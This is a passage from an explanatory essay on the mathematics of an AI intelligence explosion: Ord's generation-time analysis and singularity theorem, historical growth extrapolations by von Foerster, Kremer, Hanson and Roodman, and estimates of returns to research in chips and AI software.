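In all of these equations, an improvement helps with research as soon as it exists. Real AI systems improve in steps, because developers have to design, train and deploy a new model before it can contribute, and research continues with the old one until then. Ord compares this to the howl when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, and the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to hear, so a smooth curve describes them well, but the steps in AI research can last months or years.

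Ord calls the length of one trip around the loop the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. It can be seconds when an AI system rewrites the software that surrounds it, but it is months for a better method of initially training a model, and could be decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, also ranks the delay as shortest for software and longest for chip production, which requires new factories.

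The equation dA/dt = 0.5 × A² shows how much the steps matter. Suppose a new system takes over every six months and the pace of research stays constant in between. A starts at 1 and grows by 0.5 a year, so it reaches 1.25 after six months. The new system then raises the rate to 0.5 × 1.25², or 0.78 a year, which adds 0.39 over the next six months. The table compares these six-month steps with monthly steps and with the continuous curve.

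| Year | Continuous | Monthly steps | Six-month steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.90 | 1.64 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 3.35 | 2.31 |
| 2 | infinite | 10.8 | 3.65 |
| 2.5 | no value | about 88,000 | 6.99 |
| 3 | no value | a 230-digit number | 19.2 |

The continuous curve reaches infinity at year 2, when the six-month version has not yet quadrupled. The six-month version reaches about 3,200 in year 4 and 1.6 trillion in year 5. Both stepwise versions eventually grow double exponentially, but neither ever becomes infinite, because by any given date the loop has run a finite number of times and each run has added a finite amount.

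The argument holds for any finite gain per step, whether the generation time is fixed or shrinks without falling below some minimum, however short. Super-exponential growth without a singularity is then the normal result, whereas in the continuous equations it needed a very particular formula.

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a model in which capability rises continuously rather than in distinct generations, and each improvement takes a fixed time to reach the research workforce. Any such delay prevents capability from reaching infinity in finite time. With a delay of three months and p = 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so growth is again double exponential. Their proof doesn't cover systems in which some improvements feed back immediately and others are delayed.

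### Ord's theorem

If the steps get shorter without any minimum, a singularity becomes possible again. Yudkowsky's four-year series is an example. Ord's Singularity Theorem gives the exact conditions. Growth in steps reaches infinity on a finite date if, and only if:

- the lengths of all the steps add up to a finite time, and
- the gains from all the steps add up to infinity.

If the step lengths have no finite sum, only finitely many steps occur before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, A never rises by more than that sum, however many steps there are. If the step lengths have a finite sum and the gains do not, infinitely many steps fit into a finite time and carry A past every level.

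The condition on how long steps take is stricter than the condition on how much they gain. A singularity requires the slope of the curve, which is the height gained divided by the time taken, to become infinite. Larger gains increase the numerator, but it stays finite at every step. Infinitely many steps can fit into a finite time only if the time per step shrinks towards zero. The gains don't have to grow. If every step adds 1 to A and takes half as long as the last, A still becomes infinite in a finite time. The gains can even shrink, as long as their sum has no limit.

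The step lengths also have to shrink fast enough. Suppose that the first generation takes two years and that the time needed is inversely proportional to computer speed. If the speeds of successive generations are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the steps last 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on years, and their sum grows without limit. If the speeds are 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, all the steps together add up to about 3.3 years. Moravec's work on computer speeds had led him to the same threshold.

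Ord uses two extreme cases to show how sharp the boundary is, though some arithmetic shows that it can matter little in practice. In the first, the nth step takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, and the fourth step, just over two years in, produces a number with 620 digits. A never reaches infinity, because the total time the steps take grows without limit. In the second, the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. A reaches infinity after about 100.6 years, but it has gained only about 22 units after 20 years and about 500 after 100. People living through the two processes would find the one without a singularity far more explosive.

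Chance also affects the date. In the main model of Li and colleagues, improvements arrive at random intervals that tend to shorten as capability rises. If p is above 1, the intervals are certain to add up to a finite time, but that time varies. With the starting pace of their earlier example and improvements of 1% each, it is between 15.5 and 17.9 months in nine cases out of ten. If each improvement doubles capability, the range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months.

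These improvements are always positive. Kendiukhov instead added random shocks that could also set progress back, and whose size grew with A². In one set of simulations, the equation without shocks reached infinity after 25 periods. With shocks, growth exploded after 25 to 200 periods, and in some runs it did not explode within the 200 periods he simulated.

### How short the steps can get

Training time is an obstacle to ever-shorter steps. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI systems might keep speeding up the training of their successors. If they could do so without limit and fast enough, they would meet the first condition of Ord's theorem.

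Past efficiency gains show that training times can fall, but not that they can fall indefinitely. Halving a six-month cycle twenty times would cut it to 15 seconds, and the theorem requires the halvings to continue after that. Developers can also use an efficiency gain to train a better model in the same six months, which raises A without shortening the step. Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Loops that take seconds involve only a small part of what makes an AI system better at research. A system that repeatedly rewrites the software around it may improve for a while, but he expects the gains to run out unless the model itself changes.

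Generation time, the length of one step, is easy to confuse with doubling time, which also depends on how much each step multiplies A. A loop that doubles A in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two seconds. In the six-month example, the generation time stays constant while the doubling time shrinks. The first step multiplies A by 1.25, which gives a doubling time of about 19 months. In the half-year before year 5, A rises from 2.6 million to 1.6 trillion, which gives a doubling time of less than ten days.

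If the doubling time shrinks towards zero, growth is super-exponential, but it may or may not reach a singularity. To tell which, an observer would need to know whether the generation time is also shrinking and how far it can shrink. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and for the later stage in which it learns from tasks whose answers a computer can check.

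### The phases of an explosion

If generation times have a minimum, growth could accelerate sharply for a while and then settle down. Ord finds the following sequence plausible. Human researchers start by improving AI at a steady exponential rate. As AI systems take over more of the research, the generation time falls from human timescales towards machine timescales, and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than at first. Finally, A approaches some upper limit and levels off.

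Suppose each trip around the loop improves A by 20%. The first trip takes six months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The trips would then add up to exactly five years, and A would become infinite at that point. Now suppose no trip can take less than half a month. The first 24 trips are unaffected. They take four years and seven months and multiply A by about 80. From then on, 24 trips fit into each year, so A grows 80-fold every year. At the five-year mark, A is about 410 times its starting level instead of infinite.

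The hyperbolic model holds for more than 90% of the time before its predicted singularity, while growth speeds up from 44% a year to about 80-fold a year.

Growth returns to exponential only if each step improves A by the same percentage. If each step added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear once the steps stopped shortening. If the percentage gain rose with A, as in the six-month example, growth would stay super-exponential until A approached its limit. Ord allows for these variations, and his theory doesn't determine which applies to AI. A could also plateau before the steps reach their minimum length, and then the fast exponential phase would never occur.

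Growth can be extremely fast without continually accelerating. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. A technology that human researchers would have doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold a year, but its growth would still be exponential. He thinks this speedup alone could create many of the dangers people associate with an intelligence explosion.

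In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate how much AI progress would be compressed into less than a year if AI systems fully automated AI research and an explosion based on software alone followed. They give about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress and about a 20% chance of more than ten. These are years of progress at the recent rate, which includes gains from growing computing power, so better software would have to make up for those gains as well.

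## Forecasts drawn from the long history of growth

None of these equations determines the growth exponent p, and nobody can yet measure it for machines that do all their own research. Several authors have instead estimated it from human history. They fit a curve to world population or economic output over thousands of years and extend it into the future, without assuming anything about computers.

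### A formula for world population

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. Crowding slows growth in most species, but von Foerster and his colleagues argued that humans can communicate and so act together against nature, in which case a larger population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted this formula to them:

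N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. Its exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a p of about 2, so the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the population. In mid-November 2026 the formula's denominator reaches zero and the population it predicts becomes infinite.

Naming the day was a joke, since the date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The authors calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. They expected their great-great-grandchildren to be "squeezed to death", and their serious proposal was to cut the average family to just over two children.

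The table compares the formula with later estimates. The estimates for years up to 1950 come from the economist Michael Kremer, and the last two are rounded United Nations figures.

| Year | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million |
| 1750 | 684 million | 720 million |
| 1950 | 2.4 billion | 2.5 billion |
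| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |

Population stayed above the curve for decades after 1960. Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was ahead even in 1994. Yet the feedback had already broken down. The formula makes the growth rate equal to 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 2.1% in 1980, 3% in 1994 and 14% in 2020. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. The growth rates showed the break by the early 1980s, but anyone who checked only the totals would have had no warning for more than 25 years after the peak.

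### Why a larger population grew faster

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave an economic explanation for hyperbolic population growth. A larger population finds more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's view that technology limits population, so better farming leads to more people rather than richer ones.

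In the simplest version, technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population, and the population is proportional to the level of technology. The population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to its size, which again gives p = 2.

The economist J. Bradford De Long lists Kremer's population figures in a paper on the website of Equitable Growth, a research centre. They imply these average growth rates:

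| Period | Typical population | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 to 10,000 BC | 0.7 million | 0.00035% |
| 10,000 to 1000 BC | 14 million | 0.028% |
| 1000 BC to AD 1 | 92 million | 0.12% |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 212 million | 0.044% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 336 million | 0.094% |
| 1500 to 1750 | 553 million | 0.21% |
| 1750 to 1850 | 930 million | 0.51% |

Between the first row and the last, the typical population rises about 1,300-fold and the growth rate about 1,500-fold, close to what Kremer's model predicts. The rows between them fit less well. In the first millennium AD, growth fell to just over a third of its previous rate, although the population was more than twice as large.

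Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth. This supports his mechanism without relying on a single curve fitted to a million years of population estimates.

His model also explains why the formula of 1960 failed. Larger populations still produced new ideas, and new ideas still raised output. But over the past century or so, people in most of the world have had fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer leads to extra people.

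### Hanson's growth modes

Once technology makes people richer instead of more numerous, population no longer reflects everything an economy can do. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) therefore uses world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Hanson took most of his data from De Long and replaced the oldest population figures, which gave him 54 points going back to two million BC.

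Hanson found that a single hyperbola described them poorly. The best one reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by an average of 10%. Three exponential curves, each faster than the last, missed by only 1.7%. He joined them with a formula that economists use for combining inputs:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the contributions of the old and new modes of growth, and the larger a is, the more abruptly one replaces the other. At a = 1 the two contributions add up. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two modes that competed for land and labour, and at 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, two modes that complemented each other. The figures below come from his May 2000 revision, which also includes the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode.

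| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

If another growth mode appeared with a similar speed-up, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson sketched a case in which the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041 and the economy grows by a larger factor within six years than it had between two million BC and 2040. He was much less sure of the timing. His methods gave dates from 1976, which had already passed, to 2120.

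The narrow range of doubling times comes from only three speed-ups, one of which concerns brains rather than an economy. It also depends on how Hanson combined the curves. A plain sum of four exponentials fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%, and gives a next doubling time of between 18 days and four years. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *The Great Cycle Rule*, Hanson rounded the doubling times to 250,000, 1,000 and 15 years. Repeating the first speed-up between those figures gives a next doubling time of about three weeks, and repeating the second gives about twelve weeks.

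Later data can be used to test the industrial mode in Hanson's preferred model. In that model, the economy around 2000 is halfway through a slow change, with growth still rising towards a doubling every 6.3 years. This implies that world product should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but in Roodman's figures it only doubled. In the abstract of the December version of Hanson (2000), Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

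### Roodman's random model

Roodman did his study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. He used world product from 10,000 BC onwards. For 10,000 BC, he multiplied a population of four million by a subsistence income of $400 per person, in 1990 dollars, to get $1.6 billion. By 2019, world product was $73.6 trillion.

A hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047 fits this series very closely. It gives a world product of $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. These two values imply that p is about 1.56, which is lower than in the population models but well above 1.

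Plagues, wars and inventions make real growth irregular, so Roodman built a model in which random shocks affect all later growth. He ran it many times from 10,000 BC. The median year of explosion was 1527, but growth exploded by 3000 BC in one run and had not exploded by AD 5000 in others. Under the model, starting from the actual figure for 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the probability that growth never explodes is 1 in 10^69.

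That tiny probability assumes that the model has the right form. Roodman allowed for random events and for uncertainty in the fitted numbers, but not for the possibility that a different equation governs the economy. The 5.5-year margin in the 1960 paper had the same limitation.

He also checked how well the model predicted each figure from the data before it. World product in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and the model also underestimated world product in 1870 and 1913. Growth in the 19th century thus appears to have broken with the earlier pattern. Since 1990, four figures in a row have been lower than the model predicted.

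With p at 1.56, a smooth curve that reaches infinity 28 years after 2019 has output growing by about 6.4% a year in 2019. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only 3.7% a year. At that rate, the rule from the last section puts infinity 49 years away. If growth stayed at 3.7%, a forecaster who repeated the calculation every year would always get 49 years. As with population in 1994, total output is still close to the curve, but its growth rate has fallen well below the rate the curve implies.

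Roodman nevertheless thinks the curve has a basis in economic theory. He imagines an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units to each. This triples each input from 2 to 6 and raises output ninefold, to 36. By the same arithmetic, the third generation multiplies output by 49.

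Standard growth models avoid explosive growth by assuming that technology and population grow at fixed rates, whatever the economy produces. Robert Solow, who developed the best-known of these models, did not explain the source of technical progress. When Roodman let output affect every input, steady growth became unstable, and under broadly plausible assumptions it usually exploded. In a version where growth uses up natural resources, the economy took off and then collapsed, which is one reason he reads the model as a warning of instability rather than a timetable.

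Roodman's newer paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), keeps the date of 2047 but contrasts it with a forecast based on present conditions. Population growth will probably slow or stop by 2100 and poorer countries will have less catching up to do, so world growth might settle at 2.5% a year or less. Roodman considers that forecast reasonable too. He uses the long-run record to challenge it, much as an insurer might check a doctor's prognosis for one patient against statistics for thousands. The comparison is imperfect because the record covers only one world economy.

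### How reliable the ancient figures are

The long datasets share much of their material. For the period before 1500, the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the book *What We Owe the Future*. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged, half in jest, that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." De Long combined Kremer's population series with Maddison's modern income figures, and Hanson started from De Long's data. Because of this overlap, agreement among the curves is weaker evidence than it appears.

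Most people lived close to subsistence before about 1800, so economic historians mostly estimate ancient output by multiplying population by a roughly constant income. The output figures before that date therefore add little information to the population figures.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reported that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also looked at archaeological datasets that he believed economists had not yet analysed, and the best-grounded of these were in slight tension with hyperbolic growth. He found clear evidence that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single jump in the growth rate fitted the evidence at least as well as hyperbolic growth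 did.

The early acceleration in Kremer's series depends heavily on one estimate, the population in AD 1. With 170 million people in that year, growth averages 0.037% a year over the previous ten thousand years and 0.061% over the next fifteen hundred. If the true population was 50% higher, at 255 million, the averages become 0.042% and 0.034%, so growth slows instead of accelerating.

Garfinkel also had doubts about Kremer's theory. With more recent data for one of its main parameters, the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth. His reading on early agriculture also suggested that the model overstates how much innovation drove growth before modern times.

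In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to support much. But he argued that removing them takes away one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration and also one of the main pieces of evidence against it, since growth in that period was unusually slow for a hyperbola. The remaining evidence is the rise in growth rates over much longer periods and the acceleration after 1500, where the data are better. He added that a model with three separate exponentials has more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating curve, so a close fit from the three-exponential model is less impressive.

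Christiano's point about adjustable numbers is good, but Roodman found in his own tests that the simple model did not predict 19th-century growth. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration, which seems about right.

The choice between jumps and a smooth curve matters less than the dispute might suggest. Hanson modeled past growth as jumps and Roodman modeled it as a smooth curve, yet Hanson's forecast is at least as dramatic. A forecaster who accepts the jumps has to judge whether another is likely, and two economic transitions are a poor basis for that judgment.

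### Kurzweil's milestones

Ray Kurzweil built a similar argument on events instead of quantities. He proposed a law of accelerating returns, under which evolution and technology use the results of one stage to produce the next, so the stages become shorter. Writing made it easier to accumulate knowledge, for instance, and computers help engineers design better computers. Kurzweil plotted major milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, with how long ago each event happened on one logarithmic axis and the time until the next event on the other. The points lie near a straight line that descends towards the present.

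Uneven selection of events can produce the same straight line. Suppose an author, being less familiar with older events, picks one from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million and so on. The gap between each event and the next is then 90% of the time from the earlier event to the present, so the points form a straight line whatever the true pace of change. An author in 1700 who chose events the same way would have found history accelerating towards 1700.

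Kurzweil answered the charge of choosing convenient events by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, which gave similar slopes. That makes deliberate selection an unlikely explanation, but all the compilers might still share a bias towards recent events. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had earlier collected such lists, objected to Kurzweil's use of them because what counts as a milestone is a matter of judgement. He also argued that apparently exponential growth in nature turns out to be the early part of an S-curve.

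The well-known date of 2045 does not follow from the chart. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces it largely to a projection of computer hardware and a guess at how much machine computation it would take to transform society.

### Signs of acceleration in recent data

If a new period of rapid growth were close, economic statistics might already show it. The economist William Nordhaus devised several tests for this in 2015, treating a singularity as a large acceleration of economic growth. According to Kendiukhov's summary, the tests tended to show that a singularity was not near.

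Nordhaus saw the main question as how easily computing can replace other inputs to production. Hanson's formula for combining two growth modes can illustrate why. Let x be computing and y everything else, with both starting at 1, and suppose x grows a thousandfold while y stays the same. If a is 0.5, output rises 266-fold and computing's share of it climbs from 50% to 97%. If a is −1, the two inputs depend on each other, so output only doubles and computing's share falls to 0.1%. In an economy heading for this kind of explosion, computing's share of income should therefore be rising and productivity growth should be speeding up.

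Nordhaus wrote before the present generation of AI systems, but American economic growth has not changed much since. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that since the early 2000s growth has exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. In his 2024 book Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle", since his account implied that productivity should have risen markedly.

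These figures are evidence against an acceleration that has already begun, but weaker evidence about one that might begin soon, because a fast-growing sector hardly affects the total while it is small. In Hanson's example, the new mode raises the world's growth rate by less than 0.4% of its former value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. Christiano describes a slower version in which an automated sector doubles every year or two. When it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds ten. Statistics for the sector would give much earlier warning than statistics for the whole economy.

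### From more people to more machines

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the fall in birth rates to reconcile two facts: world output has accelerated greatly over ten thousand years, yet income per person in the most advanced countries has grown at a constant rate for the past 150. For most of that longer period, a richer economy could support more workers, who produced more ideas. This link broke in the 20th century, and rich societies now have more money to invest but do not use it to have more children. Human-level machine intelligence could restore the link between a richer economy and more workers producing ideas.

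If machines can do a researcher's work, people could use some of their output to build more of them. Extra output would then again add researchers, and much faster than births ever did, because factories can expand without waiting twenty years for a new generation to grow up. This is the best reason to think the distant past is relevant, and it rests on Kremer's mechanism rather than on the exact shape of any fitted growth curve.

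Roodman's median date of 2047 contains no information about when such machines will exist. His historical data would be much the same if nobody had ever built a neural network, so the date cannot independently confirm a forecast based on AI progress. A p of 1.56 or 2 also does not apply to a world with such machines, because it describes one in which farmers and craftsmen made most of the discoveries and population grew slowly through births.

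Kremer's simplest equation also assumes that a given number of people raises technology by the same percentage no matter how much they already know. If each doubling of technology instead takes twice as much research as the last, p is only 1, and growth stays exponential even if machines do all the research.

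## Whether discoveries get harder faster than researchers multiply

Economists have an equation that separates the two effects at work here: how much extra researchers speed up discovery, and how quickly discoveries get harder to make. Charles Jones (1995) introduced it in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* to explain why growth in rich countries had stayed roughly steady while the number of scientists multiplied:

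dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each of them is.

### Crowding and rising difficulty

The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Usually the gain is smaller, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

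The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a fixed staff improves technology by the same percentage every year. At β = 0.5, each doubling of the technology level takes the same staff 1.4 times as long as the one before, and at β = 1 it takes twice as long.

With a fixed number of researchers and any β above 0, the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Growth stays constant only if the number of researchers rises just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, which happens when λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. Technology then grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. Economists call this ratio the returns to research, r. It is also the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

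To apply the equation to AI, modellers let A stand for the efficiency of the software and replace the human researchers with programs. If C is the computing power devoted to research, the number of researchers is L = C × A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many of them on the same chips. Ord shows what follows from substituting this into Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

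If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation from earlier sections with p = 1 + λ − β. (Ord calls this exponent r, but here r always means λ/β.) Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency then adds more than enough researchers to offset the greater difficulty of the next doubling.

The machine researchers in this model grow in number but not in intelligence, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since developers could also use the machines' work to make the machines more intelligent.

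### Two cases close to the threshold

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and p is 1.1, and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If the first takes four months, all the doublings together take about five years. If λ is 0.4 and β is still 0.5, then r is 0.8 and p is 0.9, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. The table shows how far software efficiency has risen in each case, with a steady four-month doubling for comparison.

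| Time | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | Steady doubling | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.4 times | 8 times | 7.0 times |
| 2 years | 170 times | 64 times | 36 times |
| 3 years | 10,000 times | 512 times | 146 times |
| 4 years | 12 million times | 4,096 times | 499 times |
| 5 years | no value (infinite just before) | 32,768 times | 1,491 times |

After a year the three cases are still much closer together than the published estimates of how fast AI software improves.

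The slowing case also assumes that nobody buys more chips, which makes it less reassuring. If computing power keeps growing exponentially, software efficiency eventually grows exponentially too, at r/(1 − r) times the rate of computing power. With r at 0.8, software improves four times as fast as hardware, so if hardware doubles every two years, software eventually doubles every six months.

A forecaster who knew r exactly could tell whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly, because r is the ratio of λ to β and the speed depends on the difference between them. If λ is 0.12 and β is 0.10, r is again 1.2, but the series that took five years in the table takes about 24.

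### The research behind Moore's law

Hanson objected in 1998 that the number of people working on computers had grown for half a century without shortening the doubling time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues later calculated that keeping chip density doubling at its usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

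This figure, which critics of the intelligence explosion often cite, doesn't support their case in the way they suppose. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 21 times over the period, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the one before. If computers did the research, progress would stop accelerating only if each doubling needed at least 100% more research than the last.

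These numbers put r at about 5. Davidson's similar estimates for the price of computing, as reported by Forethought, are about 7 over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They are probably somewhat too high, because they count as research gains the savings that factories made through experience and larger production runs.

For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his colleagues found far weaker returns to research. Assuming λ is 1, their central estimate of β was 3.1, so r is about 0.32 and each doubling of productivity needs more than eight times as much research as the last. If research on AI software had returns this low, it would be far from producing an explosion.

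*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) examines how much can be inferred from the American data. The simplest method estimates r by dividing the growth rate of productivity by that of research effort. From 1948 to 2014 these rates were 1.41% and 5.15% a year, which gives an r of 0.27. A more careful statistical model gave about 0.25. But the two series rose so nearly in step that, for estimating λ and β separately, the 67 years of data carry about as much information as three independent observations.

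The same model's results were also consistent with λ being zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference to productivity. Few people believe that, so the measure of research effort is probably flawed. Bloom and his colleagues divided spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Alexey Guzey and co-authors had already objected that the results change with other reasonable measures, especially for Moore's law, and Erdil and colleagues think their test strengthens that criticism. The 18-fold figure and the r of 5 that follows from it are therefore less certain than they look.

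### Yudkowsky, Walsh and Thorstad on diminishing returns

Fifteen years after his exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky (2013) returned to the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He now thought the key issue was how much additional thinking a machine gets back when it uses its thinking to improve its hardware or algorithms. He proposed that people on each side write down the curve they believe this return follows and say which curves the historical evidence rules out.

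Yudkowsky drew part of his evidence from human evolution. Over a few million years, brains roughly the size of a chimpanzee's grew three or four times larger and became capable of science. Natural selection did not become more effective over that period, yet the later improvements don't seem to have needed enormously more selection than the earlier ones. He concluded that better minds had not become steeply harder to find over that range.

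That is evidence for a modest β up to the human level, but not beyond it. It also relies on the practical difference between humans and chimpanzees, much of which comes from knowledge that people have accumulated over many generations. The brain's own contribution may be much smaller than the difference in achievements suggests.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2017) argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that a machine could improve itself forever and still gain only a limited amount of intelligence. If the first improvement adds half of its original intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the starting level. He also pointed out that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it.

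Walsh's arithmetic is correct, and his example fails the second condition in Ord's theorem, that the gains must add up to infinity. But he chose the halving as an illustration, and gains that shrink more slowly can still add up to infinity. Returns also diminish in the accelerating case in the table above, where each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.4 times as much effective research as the last. A critic who claims that acceleration is impossible has to show that returns diminish fast enough to prevent it.

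The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) comes closer to doing so in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He takes the hypothesis to require that growth keep accelerating until machines far exceed human intelligence, and he argues that its defenders have given far too little evidence for such a strong claim. He cites the 18-fold increase in chip research as a sign that good ideas are running out.

The chip figure is a poor choice for that purpose because it implies an r well above 1. The estimate for the American economy would have supported his point better. But his demand for sustained acceleration is fair. Measuring r shows how returns behave today, but an explosion that carried machines far past the human level would need r to stay above 1 through a long series of doublings that nobody has observed.

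### Returns to research in software

Evidence from software bears more directly on AI that improves its own programs. Erdil and colleagues' best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers record the effect of every change. They converted gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent reductions in computation, and measured research effort by the number of test runs the developers completed each day.

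They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which makes r about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Chess software would then behave much like the slowing case in the table, although the uncertainty range includes an r of 1. Dividing the 55% annual growth in efficiency by the 23% annual growth in testing would have given an r of 2.4, almost three times as high. This shortcut is most reliable when both quantities grow exponentially, and it can mislead when λ is small, as it is here.

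For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had little more than an average rate of improvement over 4 to 21 years. They measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject. Since a single observation cannot determine several unknowns, they started from a broad range of possible values, from 0.03 to 37 for r, and calculated how much the observation narrowed it.

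| Field | Period | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 (from the standard error) |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within set limits) | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (how much practice a program needs) | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
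| Solvers for logical puzzles (SAT) | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for logic solvers lies entirely above 1. The one field with detailed data also has the lowest estimate. In computer vision and reinforcement learning, the central estimates are almost the same as the simple ratio of growth rates, which was very misleading for chess.

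The number of authors is also a weak measure of research effort. In a young field, the number of specialists grows much faster than the number of people whose work contributes to it. If the research effort behind computer vision grew more slowly than the number of authors, r is higher than the value in the table. But computers also became far more powerful over the same period, and some of the progress that the method attributes to researchers may have come from larger experiments.

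### An estimate for AI that does its own research

In a 2025 study for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Davidson tried to estimate r for AI software as a whole. They needed A to cover more than efficiency, so they counted software as having doubled when an improvement helped AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. This put smarter models and models that need less compute on the same scale.

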